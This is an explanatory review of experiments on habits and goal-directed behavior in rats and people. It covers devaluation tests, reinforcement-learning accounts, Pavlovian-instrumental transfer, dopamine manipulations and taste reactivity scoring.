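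Rats also have to learn from experience that an outcome has become more valuable. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats that were not thirsty and then tested them when they were. The rats pressed more only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty.

If a rat keeps pressing at the same rate after an experimenter removes its hunger, it may be acting on an outdated value for the food and not from habit. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that this can also happen after long training. After moderate training, tasting the pellets on a full stomach reduced later pressing. After long training, the same amount of tasting had no effect. This resembled habit but was caused by the number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry,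 not the amount of practice at the lever. When overtrained rats tasted the pellets more often while full, their pressing did fall.

Incentive learning could also affect tests of drugs. If a drug makes food less appealing, a rat that has never eaten the food while on the drug might still press normally in extinction. This could help explain why pimozide reduced pressing mainly after rats had eaten food on the drug, although those rats were also earning food during the tests.

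Researchers disagree about whether rats must taste a food again after it has been paired with illness before they work less for it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review experiments in which one pairing of sucrose with illness did not reduce lever pressing until the rats had tasted the sucrose again. Rescorla, however, found that one pairing reduced lever pressing without any further tasting.

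A difference in equipment may explain the disagreement. In the first set of experiments, rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the sucrose. They pushed the panel less even without tasting the sucrose again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing was closer to the reward.

Balleine and colleagues tested this idea by training 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sucrose. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately after the sucrose session, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. In an extinction test the next day, the immediate injection had reduced only the second action. In another experiment, letting rats taste the sucrose again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

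An experimenter who measures only the action closest to the food could therefore detect an effect of devaluation even though an earlier action has not yet changed. Letting the rat taste the food again before the test reduces this uncertainty. Specific satiety usually includes this step, because the rat keeps tasting the food as it gets full.

### What the rat might be computing

Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to get more reward, offers several accounts of what happens in a devaluation test. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-based from model-free methods. A model-based agent stores what each action leads to and how rewarding each result is, then works out an action's value when it needs to choose. A model-free agent stores only a value for each action, as in the model that Ihara and colleagues fitted to mice.

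Suppose each press on either lever has a one-in-five chance of producing food, and grain and sucrose are each worth 10. Pressing either lever then has a value of 2. If grain later makes the rat sick, a model-based agent calculates that pressing for grain is now worth 0.2 × 0, or 0, while pressing for sucrose is still worth 2, so it favors sucrose before it presses either lever again. A model-free agent still has a stored value of 2 for both. In extinction, it lowers a lever's value whenever a press produces nothing, so it presses less, but it doesn't favor sucrose. The model-based agent resembles the rat that pressed 30 and 10 times, and the model-free agent resembles the rat that pressed 20 and 20.

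A successor representation is a third possibility. The agent stores how often it expects to reach each future state if it behaves as usual, and it stores the reward for each state separately. In simplified form, the value of an action a is

value(a) = Σ M(a, s) × R(s)

M(a, s) is how often the agent expects to reach state s after action a, with less weight on visits further in the future. R(s) is the current reward in that state, and Σ sums over all states. If getting grain is one of those states, making grain worthless changes one entry in R. The value of pressing for grain then falls immediately, even though the agent has not simulated the steps between the press and the food. An agent that uses a successor representation therefore passes a simple devaluation test, as a model-based agent does.

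To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs to change the route to the reward. For example, a maze could have a left door that opens onto corridor A, which leads to a room with grain, and a right door that opens onto corridor B, which leads to a room with sucrose. After the rat has learned the maze, the experimenter makes grain worthless, then swaps the rooms at the ends of the corridors and puts the rat directly into each corridor, so it learns about the swap without going through either door.

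| | Choice after grain loses its value | Choice after the corridors also switch |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | No preference | No preference |
| Successor representation | Right door | Right door |
| Model-based | Right door | Left door |

The model-based agent combines what it learned earlier about the doors with what it has just learned about the corridors. The agent with a successor representation stores long-range predictions instead of working them out step by step, so it still predicts that the left door leads to grain. It has to go through the door again to correct that prediction.

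These simple accounts leave out two of the findings from rats. First, rats on ratio and interval schedules differed in their sensitivity to devaluation even when the chance of reward after an action was the same. Perez and Dickinson raise this as an objection to reinforcement-learning theories, which make that chance a main influence on goal-directed behavior. Second, incentive learning doesn't fit a model in which the reward for food changes automatically with hunger. Rats behave more as if they stored a separate value for each food in each state of hunger or thirst, and could update it only by eating or drinking in that state. A rat could therefore have a detailed model of what each lever does and still fail a devaluation test because its stored value for the food was out of date.

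## Decide whether insensitivity to devaluation means habit

Researchers usually infer habit from a null result, in which devaluing the food does not reduce pressing in the extinction test. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, object that a rat can fail this test for other reasons. It may be confused or forgetful, or unable to combine what it knows about the lever with the food's new value. The rat that pressed both levers 20 times after intervention M could have had any of these problems.

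### Other reasons for a null result

A rat may keep pressing because the food has not lost enough value, or because it has lost one kind of value but kept another. Turner and Balleine point out that illness might spoil a food's taste while the rat keeps pressing because the food still relieves hunger. An aversion learned in one place may also be weaker in another. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats had four of their five rounds of aversion training in the test chambers, with the levers withdrawn, which reduces this risk.

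A lesion could make a rat forget which lever earns which food. The rat would then press both levers equally, as if from habit, but still refuse the devalued food when the experimenter offered it.

Low response rates can hide an effect of devaluation because pressing has little room to fall. The difference between the levers can also fade as the test goes on. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues recommend showing how responding changes over the test, because the choice of time window can determine the result.

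They also note that many animal experiments are too small. Suppose devaluation really reduces the average number of presses from 30 to 20, and the standard deviation between rats is 12. With 8 rats in each group, an ordinary statistical test has about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. When the test misses it, the experimenter might report a habit that does not exist. An 80% chance of detection would require about 24 rats per group.

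### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. Afterward, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days of training kept pressing for it. This resembled the effect of long training in rats.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits by training people for longer, and failed each time. In the first experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to one wrist or the other. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. People made 74% fewer presses to protect that wrist and 2% fewer to protect the other, and extra training did not reliably change this.

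The last two experiments in the table closely followed Tricomi's procedure. The Bayes factor compares how well two models fit the results. A value above 1 favors the model in which extra training does not change the effect of devaluation.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
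| Avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Earn points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | 4.0 |
| Earn snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
| Earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

The last three results are moderate evidence that the extra training made no difference, and the first two are nearly uninformative. In the noise experiment, people with the most training were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those with half as much.

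De Wit's participants heard every day that they could stop pressing if they did not want more of a snack, whereas Tricomi's heard this only on the first day. Tricomi's one-day group was tested that same day, so the instruction, rather than the shorter training, could have made that group more sensitive to devaluation.

Pool and colleagues then repeated the snack experiment at several sites. On average, people pressed less for the devalued snack, and the reduction was similar after short and long training. But according to Watson and colleagues, about a third of the participants were sensitive to devaluation, while the rest pressed about equally for both snacks. *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain* repeated the procedure in an MRI scanner, which Tricomi had also used, with 61 people trained for one day and 62 for three. The results were almost the same as Pool's, so the stress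 of being in a scanner probably does not explain Tricomi's finding.

### Did the habits form too fast, or not at all?

Pool and colleagues suggested that most people had already formed a habit after one day of training, so further training could have little effect. In an exploratory analysis, people with more worry and discontent were more likely to be insensitive to devaluation after short training.

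Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned while they were full, so they could save it for later, or press just to relieve boredom. To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After training, they told people that one of the two would now cost them money.

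Of the 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behavior and 36 changed it less. The less sensitive group included 24 of the 55 people with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days. If the task created habits within a day, longer training should not have reduced the number of less sensitive people.

People who still rated the devalued reward relatively highly tended to change their behavior less (rank correlation 0.32). Similar correlations were 0.20 in the data from Pool's study and 0.28 in the MRI study. These correlations are weak, so poor devaluation may explain only some of the persistence. The warning about losing money could also have suppressed a habit by making people think harder about consequences, a concern De Wit and colleagues raised about their own experiment with points.

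Laboratory training may also be too short and too concentrated to induce habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* makes this argument, noting that everyday habits take weeks or months to develop, and presents a new task that did induce habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a habit.

These disputes also affect how researchers interpret the test in patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation, which could mean that they form unusually strong habits. But if the test mostly measures goal-directed control, they may have ordinary habits and more trouble overriding them. Similarly, a drug or lesion could make a rat keep responding by weakening its goal-directed control, without strengthening its habits.

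### Break the link between pressing and food

Contingency degradation changes what a press achieves but leaves the food's value alone. Suppose that a press has a 5% chance of producing a pellet, and that a second without a press never produces one. The experimenter then starts to deliver free pellets, with a 5% chance in each second without a press. The advantage of pressing is

ΔP = P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press)

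The amount by which pressing raises the chance of a pellet falls from 0.05 to 0. A goal-directed rat should press less, because it now gets pellets just as easily by waiting, while a rat with a habit should keep pressing. In a stricter version, pressing prevents a reward that would otherwise arrive.

This test is useful when the experimenter doubts that devaluation worked, since it does not require the rat to stop wanting the food. But as with devaluation, experimenters take a null result as evidence of habit, and a rat might keep pressing because it is slow to learn the new arrangement. A drop in pressing can be ambiguous too, because free pellets fill the rat up and draw it to the food tray. With two levers and two foods, the experimenter can give only one food free and check whether the rat cuts back mainly on the lever that earns that food. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025)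 report problems with using the test in people in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

### Let the rat earn the devalued food

Even a habit should weaken in a reacquisition test, in which pressing produces the devalued food again. Balleine and Dezfouli report that pressing drops about as fast after long training as after moderate training. If pressing does not drop, the experimenter should first check whether the food ever lost its value.

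In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, Nelson and Killcross (2013) gave 32 rats amphetamine every day for a week, a treatment that makes lever pressing insensitive to devaluation after unusually little training. A week later, the rats began learning to press a lever for a flavored solution. Half of them received eticlopride, which blocks D2 dopamine receptors, before each of the three main training sessions. Nelson and Killcross then used illness to make half of each group averse to the solution. They gave no eticlopride before the aversion sessions or the tests.

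| | Amphetamine only | Amphetamine, then eticlopride during training |
|---|---|---|
| Did the aversion reduce pressing in extinction? | No | No |
| Did it reduce pressing in reacquisition? | Yes | No |
| Did it reduce visits to the food tray in both tests? | Yes | Yes |
| Free solution drunk by averse rats | 3.3 ml | 4.2 ml |
| Free solution drunk by other rats | 6.2 ml | 7.0 ml |

From the extinction test alone, both groups would have seemed to have the same kind of habit. In reacquisition, only the eticlopride group kept pressing for a solution it had learned to dislike. Failed devaluation is an unlikely explanation, because the averse rats in this group drank about 40% less than the others and visited the tray less often. The fewer visits also count against general restlessness. Nelson and Killcross call the pressing compulsive, though they cannot fully exclude perseveration.

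A motor effect during training does not explain the result either. Eticlopride slowed pressing from about 12 to 7 presses a minute, but two other dopamine blockers also slowed pressing, and rats trained on them became sensitive to devaluation.

It is less clear whether the earlier amphetamine was necessary. Rats that had received eticlopride but no amphetamine also pressed less in reacquisition, but their eticlopride dose was 0.02 mg/kg instead of 0.05. In extinction, these rats looked less sensitive to devaluation than controls, but the two groups' devaluation effects did not differ significantly, and an effect that is significant in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. The experimenters therefore drew no conclusion about D2 receptors in normal animals.

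### Limit the time to think

People may form habits in the laboratory but override them when they have time. In a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, reviewed by Watson and colleagues, people learned which key to press for each of four symbols. Some practiced only until they were accurate, while others completed 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. People with long training were more likely to press the old key when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but they pressed the new one when they had longer. People with little training did not make these slips.

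*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* also found effects of long training by examining people's fastest responses. De Wit and colleagues had found no such effect in a speeded test in their Amsterdam experiment, but each image stayed up for 800 milliseconds, which may have been long enough for people to override a habit.

Hardwick's experiment is good evidence that a symbol can trigger a well-practiced response before a person can correct it. But the experimenters changed which key was correct, not the value of a reward, so the slips are not direct evidence of insensitivity to devaluation.

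### Look for control by a specific stimulus

A positive test of habit should show that a particular stimulus triggers a particular response. Turner and Balleine trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals, each combining a sound with a light. During one signal, only the left lever earned sucrose pellets, and during the other, only the right lever did. Both levers earned the same pellets, so a rat's desire for pellets could not determine which lever it pressed.

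After six sessions, the experimenters made half the rats averse to the pellets. In extinction, both groups favored the correct lever for each signal, and the averse rats pressed about as much as the others. The averse rats pressed less once the pellets returned, which confirmed that the aversion had worked. Confusion about the levers would not explain these results, because a confused rat should have pressed both levers about equally.

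However, following a signal is not enough to demonstrate a habit. In a second experiment with 23 rats, one signal remained reliable, but in the last three training sessions pellets were available during only half of the presentations of the other. The aversion then reduced pressing during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. The rats still favored the correct lever during the unreliable signal, so they were using both the signal and the value of the pellets. Pressing was low during this signal but even lower between signals, so there had been room for it to fall.

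The evidence for habit therefore requires both a preference for the correct lever and no effect of devaluation. The lack of a devaluation effect is still a null result, with about ten rats in each group. The control rats received harmless salt injections and never became ill, so illness itself might have reduced pressing during the unreliable signal. Illness did not reduce pressing during the reliable signal, which makes a general effect of illness less likely.

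### Habits as sequences of actions

Balleine and Dezfouli propose that a habit is a sequence of actions that the animal has learned to run as a unit. With practice, a rat might combine approaching the lever, pressing it and going to the food tray into one sequence. It would decide whether to start the sequence and then complete it without evaluating each step. The lever press could therefore persist after devaluation even though the rat had chosen the whole sequence to reach a goal.

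In one cited experiment, researchers distinguished presses followed by a visit to the tray from presses alone. Devaluation had less effect on presses followed by a visit, and these made up a larger share of presses for the devalued food than for the valued one. A simple count of presses would have missed this difference.

A task with people gave similar evidence. Their first choice usually led to a particular slot machine but occasionally to a different one, and they then chose one of the machine's two arms. After a win, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat the second, even when they had arrived at the other machine. They made the second choice in less than 379 milliseconds when they repeated it, and in more than 437 when they did not. This suggests they had selected both actions at the start.

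It is less obvious why a rat would begin a sequence that leads to food it no longer wants. Balleine and Dezfouli argue that devaluation should make the rat perform the sequence less often if the food is the outcome of the whole sequence, but not if it arrives partway through. The experimenter therefore needs to know where the sequence ends. The theory also implies that pressing could become more sensitive to devaluation during a long extinction test, as the sequence breaks down. Some overtrained rats have shown this pattern.

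### Gradual or abrupt change

Group averages can make an abrupt change look gradual. If a different mouse in a group of ten lost its sensitivity to devaluation each night, the group's average sensitivity would decline steadily over ten days.

Evidence suggests that mice can switch quickly between goal-directed and habitual control. In an experiment by Gremel and Costa that Watson and colleagues describe, mice learned to press the same lever for the same pellets on both ratio and interval schedules. Their pressing was goal-directed in one context and habitual in the other. This shows that an established habit can give way to goal-directed action when the surroundings change, but not that habits first form abruptly.

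Watson and colleagues also suggest that an animal may alternate between goal-directed and habitual presses within one test. An intermediate score could reflect a mixture of the two rather than a half-formed habit. Testing the same mouse every day would help show when the change happens, but each extinction test gives the mouse experience of pressing without reward, which could alter how it responds the next day.

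## Test whether reward cues still drive behavior: Pavlovian-instrumental transfer

A devaluation test examines what a rat knows about the food it is working for. But rats also press a lever more when a cue signals food, even a different food from the one the lever earns. A drug that weakened this effect could reduce pressing without making the food less valuable or turning the press into a habit. Pavlovian-instrumental transfer measures how much a reward cue changes a response that the animal learned separately from the cue. Many researchers use it to measure "wanting", or how strongly a reward or its cue attracts the animal.

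### The three phases

In the first phase, cue training, there is no lever. A tone plays from time to time, and while it is on, food drops into the tray whatever the rat does. In the second phase, response training, the lever is present and earns food, but the tone never plays. In the third phase, the transfer test, the rat can press the lever freely, and the experimenter plays the tone at intervals. The test is run in extinction, meaning no food is delivered, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing earns food when the tone is on.

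The first two phases train the tone and the lever separately, so when they first appear together in the test, no press has ever earned food during the tone. If the tone had played while the rat was earning food, it might have come to trigger the press directly, like the signals in Turner and Balleine's experiments on habit. If the tone makes the rat press more in the test, it is probably because the rat associates both the tone and the press with food.

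The cue could have this effect in two ways. It might excite the rat and energize whatever the rat is doing to get food (general transfer). Or it might remind the rat of one particular food and the action that earns it (specific transfer). According to *Motivational control of habits*, many studies have found specific transfer in rodents and people.

Experimenters often let the rat press without reward for several minutes before the first cue, and sometimes for a whole session the day before. This reduces pressing, which leaves more room for a cue to raise it. Some also play a control sound that has never predicted food, because any noise might rouse the rat.

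### Measuring both kinds of transfer in one animal

An experiment with one cue and one lever cannot separate the two kinds of transfer. *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions* (Corbit and Balleine, 2005) used three cues, three foods and two levers. The table shows one version of the design; other rats learned different pairings.

| Cue training | Response training | Test without food |
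|---|---|---|
| Tone predicts pellets | Left lever earns pellets | Each cue, with a lever available |
| Noise predicts sucrose | Right lever earns sucrose | |
| Clicker predicts a salty carbohydrate solution | | |

Suppose the left lever is available, and the rat presses it four times a minute when no cue is on. The score for each cue is the pressing rate during the cue minus the rate before it.

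| Cue | Presses per minute before the cue | Presses per minute during the cue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (same food as the lever) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Noise (the other lever's food) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Clicker (food that neither lever earns) | 4 | 7 | 3 |

Specific transfer is the difference between the first two scores, 6 − 0 = 6. General transfer is the score for the clicker, 3. The noise also predicts food, but it would be a poor measure of general transfer because, unlike the clicker, it biases the rat toward one lever. It reminds the rat of sucrose and therefore of the right lever, which may reduce pressing on the left one.

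The subtraction score has a weakness when a drug slows movement. If Drug N halves all pressing, the rat presses twice a minute before the tone and five times a minute during it. Its score falls from 6 to 3, although the tone still multiplies pressing by two and a half. A ratio avoids this, as the devaluation index does:

elevation ratio = C / (C + B)

C is the rate during the cue and B is the rate before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the cue had no effect. The rat scores 10/14, or 0.71, without the drug and 5/7, also 0.71, with it. Like the devaluation index, the ratio is unreliable when counts are low. A rat that goes from no presses to one scores 1, the same as a rat that goes from none to twenty. Reporting the raw rates as well is safest.

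### Two parts of the amygdala

Corbit and Balleine designed their experiment to settle a disagreement about the amygdala, a brain structure that helps link events with their emotional importance. Some researchers found that damage to its basolateral part abolished transfer, while others found that only damage to its central nucleus did. The first group used two levers and two foods, and the second used a single lever and a single cue, so they might have been measuring different kinds of transfer.

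The experiment began with 12 rats with each type of lesion and 12 that had surgery without a lesion. Each cue lasted two minutes, and food arrived at random times during it, about every 30 seconds. After ten sessions of cue training, all three groups visited the food tray more during the cues than before them, and to a similar degree. The lesions had not stopped the rats from learning that the cues predicted food.

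| | No lesion (12 rats) | Basolateral lesion (10 rats) | Central lesion (10 rats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses per minute without a cue | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Specific transfer | Yes | No | Yes |
| General transfer | Yes | Yes | No |

The two lesions had opposite effects, which rules out the possibility that specific transfer is just more fragile than general transfer and is lost first after any brain damage. The basolateral result alone could not have ruled this out. A motor problem is also unlikely, because the groups pressed at similar rates between cues and each lesioned group still pressed faster during at least one kind of cue.

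The groups were small, and the test for a different pattern across groups only just reached significance. Specific transfer was also somewhat weaker than normal in rats with central lesions. But an earlier experiment also supports the result for the basolateral lesion. In it, 20 rats with that lesion showed no specific transfer, while 10 with central lesions and 10 without lesions did.

The rats with basolateral lesions in that earlier experiment had also failed a devaluation test, pressing about equally for a food they had just filled up on and one they had not. They ate less of the food they had filled up on, so they could tell the two apart. Corbit and Balleine suggest that these rats could not link each lever to the value of its food, or had come to rely on habit. Either would also explain why a cue for one food did not direct them to the matching lever. A count of total presses during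 the cues might have missed this problem, since cues could still increase the rats' pressing overall.

### Raising and blocking dopamine

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* summarizes a 2000 experiment in which Wyvell and Berridge raised dopamine levels by injecting amphetamine into the shell (the outer part) of rats' nucleus accumbens and then gave them a transfer test. The rats pressed the lever more than usual while a cue for sugar was on, but not between cues or during a sound that did not predict sugar.

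In this experiment, the extra presses came and went with the cue, which suggests that dopamine in the accumbens amplifies the cue's motivating effect. A drug that made rats restless should have raised pressing throughout the session, as methamphetamine did in some of Bailey and colleagues' tests. A drug that made rats value sugar more should have done the same.

This effect can also occur without a drug that raises dopamine. Peciña, Schulkin and Berridge (2006), in *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, found that injecting corticotropin-releasing factor, a brain chemical better known for its role in stress, into the accumbens shell strengthened the effect of a sugar cue.

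Blocking dopamine should make a reward cue less motivating. Ostlund and Maidment (2012), in *Dopamine Receptor Blockade Attenuates the General Incentive Motivational Effects*, tested whether it also stops the cue from directing rats to the correct lever. They trained 24 rats with two cues, two levers and two foods, then tested each rat once after a saline injection and once after 0.5 mg/kg of the dopamine blocker flupenthixol.

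To measure how much the cues energized the rats, the researchers added up the presses on both levers and calculated the elevation ratio. It was reliably above 0.5 after the saline injection but not after flupenthixol. To measure whether the cues guided the rats' choice of lever, they calculated the percentage of presses on the lever that earned the same food as the cue. In the second minute of the cue, this was reliably above 50% with or without the drug. The rats on flupenthixol could therefore still hear the cues, remember which food each one predicted, and pick the matching lever.

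This result depends partly on the choice of score. When Ostlund and Maidment analyzed ordinary press rates, the drug's overall effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and they found no reliable evidence that the drug acted differently during the cues than before them. Their design also had no third cue, so they measured the "general" effect as a rise in total pressing, which could have included specific transfer.

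Flupenthixol had little effect on pressing before the cues came on, which counts against a gross motor problem. But rats press slowly in these tests, so a rat with a mild impairment might manage that rate and still be unable to press faster when a cue comes on.

*Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (Halbout, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence that the rest of the rat's behavior can stay intact. The researchers gave rats' midbrain dopamine neurons an artificial receptor, so that a drug with little other effect would temporarily inhibit them. While the neurons were inhibited, a food cue no longer increased pressing, but it still made the rats more likely to check the food tray after each press. Devaluing the food also still reduced pressing. In rats without the receptor, the drug did not reliably change the cue's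 effect on pressing.

In another experiment, they inhibited only the dopamine fibers that reach the accumbens. The cue still raised pressing, but by less than usual. Inhibiting the fibers that reach the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, made no reliable difference.

### Does the food still have to be worth having?

A cue can make a rat press a lever for a food it would refuse to eat. In several experiments since the late 1980s, Colwill, Rescorla and Holland used illness to give rats an aversion to a food, then played the cue that had predicted it. The rats still favored the lever that had earned that food, and specific transfer was about as strong as before. Extra presses during a cue are therefore not evidence that the animal currently wants the outcome. Cues that are always present might also keep an animal pressing for a devalued food, which would make its behavior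 look like habit.

General transfer seems to depend more on the animal's needs. Ostlund and Maidment describe a 1994 experiment in which Balleine trained thirsty rats to press for water. A cue for food pellets raised their pressing as much as a cue for water did. When the rats were thirsty but full, the food cue made them press less. In 2007, Corbit and colleagues found that feeding rats freely abolished general transfer but left some specific transfer. In Holland's 2004 results, however, general transfer survived when illness had devalued the food that the cue predicted.

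Lingawi and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, tested the effect of a full stomach instead of illness. Their 24 rats learned that a sound predicted one type of pellet and that pressing a lever earned another. Before the test, eight rats spent an hour eating the pellets that the sound predicted, eight ate a third type not used in training, and eight ate nothing. The sound increased lever pressing only in the rats that had eaten nothing.

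Since the unrelated pellets had the same effect as the predicted ones, general transfer must depend on hunger and not just on the value of the food the cue predicts. This may also explain Holland's result, because rats with an aversion to one food are still hungry. Lingawi and colleagues suggest another reason, that illness reduces the rats' motivation less than satiety does. The fed rats still remembered the sound, because they went to the food tray more often in response to it than to a neutral sound.

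For specific transfer, the satiety experiments of 2022 disagree with one another.

| | Rats | Food before the test | Specific transfer for the devalued food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingawi and colleagues | 16 | Both foods, in turn, for an hour | Weaker but present |
| Lingawi and colleagues | 16 | One food for an hour | Weaker but present |
| Sommer and colleagues | 23 | One food for 40 minutes | Present |
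| Panayi and Killcross, two levers | 16 | One food for an hour | Reversed |
| Panayi and Killcross, one lever at a time | 14 | One food for an hour | Absent |

In *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats*, Sommer, Münster and colleagues (2022) also tested two ways of making rats less hungry in general: a day of free chow and a high dose of a drug that blocks the hunger hormone ghrelin. Both weakened specific transfer, and the rats no longer reliably favored the matching lever, though Sommer and colleagues argue that the remaining effects were substantial.

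Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, object that rats in the other two groups were already pressing less for the devalued food before the cues came on. To see why this matters, suppose a rat that has filled up on pellets presses both levers slowly during a cue that predicts pellets.

| | Presses per minute before the cue | Presses per minute during the cue | Score |
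|---|---|---|---|
| Lever for pellets (same food as the cue) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lever for sucrose (different food) | 6 | 2 | −4 |

Subtracting the scores gives 0 − (−4) = 4, which looks like specific transfer even though the cue has not raised pressing for pellets. Panayi and Killcross argue that something like this happened when Lingawi and colleagues devalued one food. In Panayi and Killcross's own experiments, the rats pressed for ten minutes without reward before the first cue, and by then they were pressing at similar rates for both foods.

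Unequal starting rates cannot explain the whole disagreement. In Sommer and colleagues' experiment, a cue for the devalued food raised pressing on the lever for that food. Panayi and Killcross acknowledge that unequal starting rates would not easily explain why their rats pressed *more* for the other food when they heard the cue for the devalued one. The experiments also used different foods and amounts of training.

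Their own explanation is habituation. After an hour of drinking lemon-flavored sucrose, a rat may respond less to the flavor, and a cue may then be less able to bring it to mind. If so, the cue could not lead the rat to the matching lever, however much the rat valued the sucrose. An aversion learned days earlier would not have this effect. This would explain why specific transfer survives illness-induced aversion better than satiety. It may also explain why transfer survived when Lingawi's rats alternated between two foods, since variety tends to reduce habituation.

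Panayi and Killcross did not test habituation directly. They suggest giving the rat a brief taste of something new after the meal, which should undo habituation and restore specific transfer. Lingawi and colleagues favor a model in which the cue selects an action by bringing its food to mind, while the food's value determines how strongly the cue drives that action. This model predicts that satiety will weaken specific transfer but not abolish it.

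Until someone resolves this, devaluing the food with illness is the better test of whether a cue's effect depends on that particular food's value. A loss of specific transfer after a large meal could mean that the food has lost its value, that the rat is less hungry or that the cue no longer brings the food to mind.

### When a cue makes the rat stop pressing

A cue that predicts food very soon can reduce pressing, because the rat's best move is to go to the tray and wait. This effect, called positive conditioned suppression, can make a strong expectation of food look like weak motivation.

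In *Flexible control of Pavlovian-instrumental transfer based on expected reward value* (Marshall, Halbout and colleagues, 2023), 26 rats learned to press a lever for pellets and then heard 30-second cues that ended with one, three or nine free pellets. The one-pellet cue raised pressing, while the three-pellet and nine-pellet cues lowered it, especially toward the end of the cue. This contradicts the prediction that cues for larger rewards raise pressing more.

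Marshall and colleagues conclude that the rats held back from pressing because they expected a valuable reward, not because they were too busy at the tray. If tray visits had kept the rats from pressing, they should have pressed least in the parts of a cue when they visited the tray most. Only two of the 44 correlations between pressing and tray visits were significant, and neither was after correction for the number of tests. Each correlation used only about a dozen 10-second periods, so it could have detected only a strong relationship. But the rats also often pressed and then went straight to the tray, and each action interrupted the other for only about a second.

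A second experiment, with 16 rats, supports this. One cue predicted three banana pellets and the other three chocolate pellets, and illness then made the rats averse to one flavor. The cue for the devalued flavor suppressed pressing less than the other cue did and prompted fewer visits to the tray. The suppression therefore depended partly on the predicted food's current value and was not just an automatic reaction to the sound.

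Whether a cue raises or lowers pressing depends on how precisely it predicts food. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, when food always came 30 seconds after a cue began, rats pressed less and visited the tray more as that moment approached. Rats also went to the tray without pressing more during cues that signaled food was likely, but they pressed much more during cues that signaled it was unlikely. Corbit and Balleine used two-minute cues with food at unpredictable times, so the rats had little reason to stop and wait at any particular moment.

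These findings make drug effects harder to interpret. Suppose a cue normally raises pressing by six presses a minute, but by only one after Drug P. The drug may have weakened the cue's motivating effect, or it may have suppressed pressing by making the rat expect the food sooner or more confidently. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can count presses and tray visits in 10-second periods throughout the cue. If pressing drops mainly near the time when food used to arrive, and tray visits increase, suppression is more likely. If pressing is lower throughout the cue and tray visits have not increased, a weaker motivating effect is more plausible, provided that the rat presses normally between cues. Repeating the test with a longer cue, or one that predicts food less reliably, should reduce any suppression and show whether the cue can still increase pressing.

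The number of tray visits can be misleading. The nine-pellet cue suppressed pressing more than the three-pellet cue did, but it did not reliably produce more visits. Marshall and colleagues had the impression that rats expecting a large reward visited less often but stayed longer, so in their second experiment they also timed how long each rat kept its head in the tray.

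## Separate wanting from liking with taste reactivity

A rat may press a lever for sugar because it enjoys the taste, or because it is attracted to the sugar or a cue for it. The tests described so far mostly measure what an animal does to get a reward, so they don't easily separate these two causes. In a taste reactivity test, the experimenter puts a solution straight into the rat's mouth and films its reactions, so the rat does not need to approach, choose or work for anything.

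### How to run and score the test

Researchers first surgically implant a thin tube that runs from the inside of the rat's cheek to the top of its head. In Berridge and Robinson's version of the test, the rat spends five minutes getting used to a transparent chamber and then receives one milliliter of solution through the tube over a minute. A mirror under the clear floor reflects its mouth into a video camera. Afterward, someone watches the video at a tenth of normal speed or slower and counts the reactions.

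| Category | Reactions |
|---|---|
| Positive | Rhythmic tongue protrusions, sideways tongue protrusions, paw licks |
| Aversive | Gapes, headshakes, chin rubs, face washing, forelimb flails, paw treading |
| Neutral | Rhythmic mouth movements, letting the solution drip out |

Sugar mostly produces positive reactions, and bitter quinine mostly produces aversive ones. Human babies make related facial expressions to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and apes and monkeys make them too.

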